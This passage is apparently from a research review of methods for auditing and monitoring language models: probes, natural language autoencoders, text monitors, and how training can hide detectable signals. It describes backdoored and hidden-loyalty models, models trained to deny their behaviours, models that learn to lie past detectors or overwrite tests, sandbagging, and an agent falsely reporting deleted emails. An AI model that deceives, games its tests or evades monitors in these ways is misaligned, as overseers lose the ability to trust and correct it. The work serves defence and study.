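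Some of the failure may be due to the investigator, Haiku 4.5, which is one of Anthropic's smaller models. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. The internal tools were also limited. The logit lens read one layer on 50 general prompts, and no tool compared the suspect with its base model. Such a comparison greatly helped the AI auditor in Minder and colleagues' experiment, although the models there had narrower training. AuditBench shows that giving an agent a list of words from the logit lens helps little, but not that internal evidence in general is unhelpful.

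How researchers train their models also affects these comparisons. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 small models that had hidden decision rules, using a method that does less damage to general ability. The more a model's general knowledge and chat quality recovered, the more the logit lens improved at helping an agent work out its rule. Across another 19 models, the lens's success had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge. Crude training can therefore make a lens look worse than it would on a capable model, although narrow training data can make it look better.

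Damage to the models is probably not the main reason the lens did badly in AuditBench, since the three models that Sheshadri and colleagues checked kept about 95% of the original model's ability to follow instructions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is still unclear whether gains on implanted behaviours carry over to behaviours that arise on their own.

### Reading a motive without the training data

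Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied a natural language autoencoder, the decoder that describes activations in sentences, to the model from the Marks game. They trained the decoder on general text, without the documents that had taught the model about the 52 biases. But the decoder started as a copy of that model, so its weights contained some trace of those documents.

An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then investigated the model. To win, the auditor had to show that the model knew it was exploiting recognised flaws in reward models, not just that it behaved oddly. In a typical winning audit, the auditor asked for a recipe, saw that the model had added chocolate, and decoded activations from across the answer into descriptions, some of which identified the behaviour as a case of known reward-model bias.

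Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with this decoder, and less than 3% of the time without it, even with other internal tools. This is the clearest case in which auditors learned something from activations that they did not learn from conversation. A behavioural test can show that a model adds chocolate to recipes, but not whether the model internally represents the reason for doing so.

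If every audit had an independent 12% to 15% chance of success, ten audits would produce at least one correct explanation 72% to 80% of the time. The auditor would then have to work out which reports to believe. The decoder's output often contains made-up details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true.

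The result is also limited to one model, and the choice of layer mattered. The output of a decoder for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the idea of reward-model bias that connects them. The decoder did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that auditors found. The researchers had also revised an earlier grading rule to give credit for evidence from a model's internals. That was reasonable, because the old rule undervalued such evidence, but it makes comparison with earlier games harder.

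Searching the right training data worked better. When auditors could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, they often found these documents almost immediately, and the decoder did not help the auditors further. Auditors who could search all the training data did worse because they assumed the problem came from later training and looked mainly there. The decoder did help this second group.

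Compute requirements also limit the method. Training a decoder for a model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, not counting the preparatory fine-tuning. The decoder generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so decoding every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that a backdoored model may be unable to generate a description of its trigger even if a simpler internal method can detect it.

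### A loyalty that behavioural audits missed

Lamerton and Roger built models that are closer to sleeper agents. They trained Qwen models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only if the user already held extreme views of that kind. With other users, or if the acts would benefit somebody else, the models behaved like ordinary assistants. The hidden behaviour appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition and in at most 2.5% of the others.

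Auditors tried five behavioural techniques, including direct questions and prefilled answers, with different amounts of information about the secret. Those who did not know the politician's name detected nothing in 1,800 answers across the three models and a fourth trained without counterexamples, even if they knew what kind of user set off the behaviour. When auditors knew the name, the highest success rate for any technique on any model was 17%.

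Reading the training data worked better here as well. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful conversations into ordinary chat and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random examples from each mixture. When about 3% of the data was harmful, a sample would contain only about three harmful examples. Haiku gave three examples its highest rating, and one of them was harmful. If one in three flagged examples is harmful, an auditor with access to the data has enough reason to examine it more closely.

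Nobody has reported trying internal methods on these models. Lamerton and Roger suggest that such methods might succeed, and cite Anthropic's defection probe as a reason for hope. Some methods may work poorly, because the training penalised any departure from the original model's output probabilities on ordinary chat, and for the main models the remaining difference was tiny. Methods that compare output probabilities on ordinary text, such as Diff Mining, would therefore have little difference to detect. Comparing weights might work better, because the penalty applies to the model's outputs and does not limit how far its weights move.

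### Monitoring single actions

A monitor can score each action a model takes in deployment. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes they had trained on the FIBS dataset in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated workplaces where an agent uses tools. The agent had an ordinary task in every run, and in some runs its system prompt also told it to complete a side task the user had not asked for. As in their tests on hidden goals, the researchers added a follow-up question after each action, this time "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?"

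The best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the best text monitor, a language model given a transcript of the agent's actions. In a second set of environments, BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. The text monitors did not have access to the agent's system prompt or reasoning, so these results do not show that probes would beat a monitor given both. But probes need far less compute, because they reuse activations the agent has already produced.

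The practical difference is larger than the small lead in AUROC suggests. At thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless steps, the best probe on a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, another large model. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including those that produce too many false alarms to be usable. A detector that scores every harmful action above 98 of 100 harmless ones and below the other two has an AUROC of 98%, but it catches nothing at a threshold that allows only one false alarm in 100.

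These agents were following instructions to sabotage, so a probe might detect the instructions instead of the sabotage. The test makes this less likely because its harmless steps included those an agent took before it began the side task. The instructions were already in the prompt during those steps, so a probe that detected only the instructions would have flagged them too. The results therefore support using probes to catch an agent that knowingly departs from its task, but they do not show that probes would catch one that learned to do so in training.

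Agents can also deceive users without any instruction to do so. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave agents everyday jobs such as managing email and returning purchases, and put them under pressure with conflicting orders, broken files or limits on searching. They checked the agents' reports against the record of what had happened. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search allowance, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every email the user wanted removed.

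For explicit false claims, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of neutral turns, it caught 7 of the 37 deceptive runs. At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% it caught all 37. These false-positive rates are per turn, and the runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If errors on different turns were independent, a 1% rate per turn would produce a false alarm in about 15% of honest runs of that length.

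The sample is small, so the recall figures are rough. Gemini made the false claims, but Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the Gemini transcripts. Those activations can reflect what GLM inferred from the text, but not anything that Gemini represented and left out of the transcript. The method is therefore closer to monitoring text than to reading the deceptive model's internal state. The result is still useful evidence that a probe with a high AUROC can have poor recall at a strict threshold.

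### How many false alarms for each catch?

Whether a monitor is usable depends on how rare sabotage is. Let p be the share of actions that are sabotage, r the monitor's recall and f its false-positive rate. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is sabotage, and that the monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

$$\frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{catches}}=\frac{f(1-p)}{r\,p}=\frac{0.01\times0.9999}{0.9\times0.0001}\approx 111$$

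Perfect recall would only reduce the number of false alarms per catch from 111 to 100, while a false-positive rate of 0.1% would reduce it to 11. If recall were only 18.9%, as in the strictest test in AgentDecept, there would be about 529 false alarms per catch. When recall is already high, developers of monitors for rare sabotage therefore have more to gain from reducing false alarms than from raising recall by a few points.

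A second check can reduce the false alarms to a manageable number. Suppose that a language model reviews everything the probe flags, and that it too has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. If their errors are independent, both would flag 81 of the 100 acts of sabotage in a million actions, along with about 100 harmless actions, or 1.2 false alarms per catch. The real ratio would probably be higher, because both may flag the same unusual but harmless actions. The probe would run on every action, but the language model, which needs more compute, would review only about one in a hundred.

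### Which method for which task?

Internal signals have worked better for monitoring than for auditing, probably because a monitor answers a question specified in advance, such as whether an action departs from the user's request. Researchers can train a probe on labelled examples of this. An auditor of a whole model does not know what to look for and has to use internal evidence to form a hypothesis. In AuditBench, the investigator often missed the hypothesis that the evidence suggested.

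For a whole-model audit, the training data is the best place to start if the auditor can get it. With only the model, the auditor should begin with large batches of varied prompts, including some that have the model write raw text and user messages, since these may reproduce some of the training data. If the base model is available, it is also worth comparing its weights or activations with those of the audited model, although the blind games have not tested this. Natural language autoencoders are better suited to a later stage, once the auditor has found an odd behaviour and wants to explain it.

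The most promising design for monitoring runs a probe on every action, backed by a text monitor, provided the operator sets the threshold using harmless traffic similar to that in actual use. For trained-in sabotage, researchers should first establish whether the probe still works when the prompt doesn't order sabotage. They could test this by running the FIBS probes on a sleeper agent that plants vulnerabilities and on a matched control.

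## Can training hide the signal?

Researchers tested most of the detectors above on models not trained to evade them. Further training can make a detector less informative, sometimes unintentionally. Three kinds of training pose this risk, and discussions often conflate them although their aims differ. Training against confession teaches a model to deny what it does. Training with a detector uses the detector's outputs to make a model more honest, but may teach it to fool the detector instead. Training to remove internal traces is intended to defeat detection.

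### Training a model not to confess

Sheshadri and colleagues implanted hidden behaviours in their AuditBench models, but many of the models admitted to them when asked. The team therefore collected prompts that drew out confessions and had a language model rewrite the answers to remove anything revealing. They trained half the models to imitate the rewritten answers through supervised fine-tuning. They trained the other half with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which uses bad examples as well as good ones, and used the original confessions as the bad examples. The KTO models confessed less often.

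The table shows how much the five internal tools changed the investigator's average success rate, compared with chat alone.

| How the model learned its behaviour | After supervised fine-tuning against confession | After KTO against confession |
|---|---|---|
| From invented documents | Up 6.7 points | Down 3.5 points |
| From example conversations | Changed by less than 1 point | Down 3.8 points |

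The two drops may be partly due to chance. Each chat-only figure comes from 224 audits, so its standard error is up to about 3 points. The evidence that KTO removed the benefit on document-trained models is stronger, because the change there is about 10 points. The comparison may also put the tools at a slight disadvantage, since the team had refined them only on models with the weaker training.

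Unlike some other methods, having the suspect model continue batches of raw text succeeded almost as often on the document-trained KTO models (82.6% of audits) as on their more weakly trained counterparts. But on the KTO models trained on conversations, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

If training a model to give different answers makes its activations less useful for detecting a hidden behaviour, the model may have become better at concealing the behaviour, or it may have lost the ability to describe it. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, lean towards the second explanation. They applied a natural language autoencoder to document-trained AuditBench models at the start of a forced confession. Its descriptions named the hidden behaviour 32% to 41% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, but only 5% to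 6% of the time after KTO. The KTO models also displayed their behaviours in unnatural, sometimes incoherent ways on ordinary prompts.

The decoder result fits either explanation, because a model could represent a behaviour while carrying it out but not while denying it. If so, auditors would do better to read activations during the behaviour than on general questions, which is where the AuditBench tools read them.

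Prasanna and colleagues also partly overcame the concealment. They trained a fresh copy of the original Llama model to imitate a suspect model's answers to everyday requests, then questioned the copy. Under the most direct prompt, suspects with the weaker training confessed 22% of the time on average, and their copies reached 65% at the best point in training. Knowledge of the behaviour apparently transferred faster than the tendency to hide it. For suspects trained with KTO, the rate rose only from 0.3% to 7%. Copies of a model without a hidden behaviour rarely produced matching confessions, so imitation alone does not explain the increase.

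Another tool suggests that at least some self-knowledge survives training against confession. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of models to have known behaviours, then trained one small set of added weights that makes any of these models describe its own behaviour. An auditor can attach the same weights to a new suspect model built from the same base model. On AuditBench, an investigator with this adapter succeeded in 59% of audits, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier internal tool. The lead may be smaller than these figures suggest, because Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their own best tool.

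Shenoy and colleagues also tried a harder case, in which the suspect model had its hidden behaviour before the adapter's training began. They tested two such models, one of which faked solutions to programming problems. Neither had ever disclosed its behaviour in response to direct questions or adversarial prompts, but with the adapter, 8% of one model's answers and 10% of the other's described it. However, the adapter has a high false-positive rate, because it often makes models report behaviours that appeared in its training but that they do not have. When the researchers applied it to the two sandbagging models from the game run by Taylor and colleagues, 33% of answers mentioned sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of answers from comparable models that did not sandbag.

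### When a lie detector helps to train the model

A developer with a good lie detector will be tempted to use it during training. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested the effect of doing so. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, a finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened with an app's recommendations, and the system prompt includes the fact that the app recently showed unsuitable content to children.

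The detector was a linear probe trained on 5% of the examples. The researchers then simulated labellers who chose between the two answers with its help. If the detector missed a lie, the labellers preferred it to the truth 73% of the time. If the detector caught it, they did so only 5% of the time. With a detector whose recall is r, the labellers therefore choose the lie at a rate of

$$q(r)=0.05\,r+0.73\,(1-r)$$

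A model that only learned the labellers' preferences would lie at this rate, and a model that also learned which lies go undetected would lie more. Cundy and Gleave trained Llama models with two algorithms, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and GRPO. DPO trains the model on the fixed pairs of answers. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own answers and learns which ones score well.

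| Algorithm | Detector's recall | Rate at which labellers choose the lie | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 34% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 17% | 15% |

GRPO produced a mostly honest model when the detector was sensitive. When the detector's recall fell below roughly 70% to 75%, GRPO produced models that lied in over 85% of their answers and nearly always evaded detection. DPO models lied in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic levels of recall, probably because their own lies were never tested against the detector during training.

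A third condition was how strongly training kept the model close to an honest reference model. When the detector's recall was around 70%, a strong constraint brought GRPO's deception rate towards zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. When recall was around 90%, the strength of the constraint mattered much less.

The detector was still somewhat useful even on the dishonest models. Many of their lies scored just below the alarm threshold but well above honest answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave took these scores from the original model's activations as it read the new answers. The dishonest models had therefore learned to produce wording that the detector misjudged, but the experiment does not show whether their own internal representations of lying had changed.

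### When the probe reads the model in training

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tests for such a change. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems where it could get full reward by overwriting the tests. A probe or a language model judge flagged suspected cheating, and flagged answers earned less reward, but the model was still cheating at the end of most runs.

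To find out how the models got past the probe, the researchers gave the same answers x to the trained model and the original one, and compared the probe's scores f:

$$\text{drift}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[f(h^{\text{trained}}(x))-f(h^{\text{original}}(x))\big]$$

If the probe scores a cheating answer 0.8 on the original model's activations and 0.5 on the trained model's, the drift is −0.3. Both models read the same text, so the difference must come from inside the model. In every run with the probe, the model first learned to cheat in ways the probe had always misclassified. Its activations drifted only after cheating had become common.

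Good behaviour did not guarantee that the probe still worked. A probe built from cheating in three earlier runs suppressed cheating in seven new ones, but the drift in those seven runs averaged −0.32. A developer who checked only the model's answers would have concluded that both the model and the probe were fine.

Accuracy before training poorly predicted which monitors would succeed. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made their mistakes at random. These performed at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Random mistakes give a model no pattern to exploit, whereas a real monitor tends to misjudge the same kinds of answer each time.

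The researchers also found that the more the monitor's verdict counted towards the reward, the less the models cheated, but the more their activations drifted away from the probe. Leaving flagged answers out of training prevented the drift, though models could still learn to cheat from the answers the probe missed.

The interpretability company Goodfire has reported more encouraging results. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained a model on number puzzles where it could cheat by opening a forbidden file. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it soon opened the file every time. When a probe's score also affected the reward, cheating almost disappeared and the model solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly.

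The original probe had a balanced accuracy of 98% before training. After training, its accuracy was still 87% to 90% in most set-ups, but it fell to 57% in the one where training could also adjust the activations directly to suit the probe. A new linear probe fitted to the trained model reached 97% to 98% in every case, so the information was still there, but in a form that the original probe could no longer read reliably.

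These results are compatible with the drift that Wong and colleagues measured. If the scores of cheating and honest answers both fall, a probe can still rank them correctly while its old threshold misses most of the cheating. But refitting a probe requires labelled examples of the misbehaviour, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor does not have.

These experiments also do not show what would happen to a sleeper agent. A detector can only influence behaviour that occurs in training. If the trigger never appears there, the detector has nothing to flag, and the backdoor may survive for the same reason it can survive ordinary safety training.

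### Training to remove internal traces

An attacker could also train a model to evade a known detector, and such training has defeated individual detectors. In the November 2026 comparison by Petrowitsch and colleagues, no method withstood every change they tried.

A failed detector does not mean that the trace has gone. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels of monitoring, which allow the auditor progressively more freedom:

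1. Reuse the original probe.
2. Fit a new linear probe at the same layer.
3. Fit a nonlinear probe at the same layer.
4. Read a different layer.
5. Have a different model read the input or output.

In one image classifier, linear probes for a picture's background did little better than chance at one layer, even after refitting. A nonlinear probe at that layer still had an AUROC above 98%, and linear probes worked again within two layers. In other cases, a new nonlinear probe failed too. Anyone claiming that training has hidden a signal therefore needs to specify which detectors it is hidden from.

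Because undetectable backdoors are theoretically possible, no test can certify an arbitrary model as clean. Some backdoors may still be detectable, and an attacker who fine-tunes a model on a few thousand examples may not produce an undetectable one. The limit also concerns finding a backdoor before it is triggered. Once the trigger appears and the model writes flawed code, a reviewer can examine that code even if no one could have found the backdoor earlier.

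The value of a clean result depends on which backdoors the detector can find. Suppose 1% of models have a backdoor and a detector wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If it catches 80% of the backdoors, a model that passes has about a 0.2% chance of having one. If attackers have adapted and it catches only 10%, the chance is about 0.95%, almost the same as the 1% before the test. An auditor should therefore state which kinds of backdoor the test has been shown to catch, and how often.

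### What defenders can do

Petrowitsch and colleagues advise auditors to compare the suspect model's weights with the base model's, and to compare activations or outputs as well, because these methods failed on different models. Suppose two methods each miss 20% of backdoors. Together they miss only 4% if their misses are independent, but the second method adds nothing if it misses the same backdoors as the first. Flagging a model when either method does also increases false alarms, to nearly 10% if each method has an independent false-alarm rate of 5%.

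Developers should keep some detectors out of training, as Cundy and Gleave recommend, so that they can check whether the model has adapted to the others. The reserved detectors need to be of a different kind from those used in training. In three runs by Wong and colleagues, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30% to 34% for three judges the model had never trained against. All four judges were language models with the same prompt, so they probably shared weaknesses.

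For probes, a developer can save a fixed set of labelled answers before training and score them again with the trained model's activations. A large shift in the scores would mean that the old threshold is no longer valid. The developer can also run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, whose activations cannot drift, but this copy, like the probe in AgentDecept, has access only to the text.

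Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditing tools on models trained in several ways, because nobody knows which of these models future misaligned ones will resemble. For covert sabotage, researchers could build sleeper agents that all plant the same security flaw but learned to do so from different kinds of data, with and without training against confession. Each would need its own matched control, so that detecting the training against confession isn't mistaken for detecting the sabotage.
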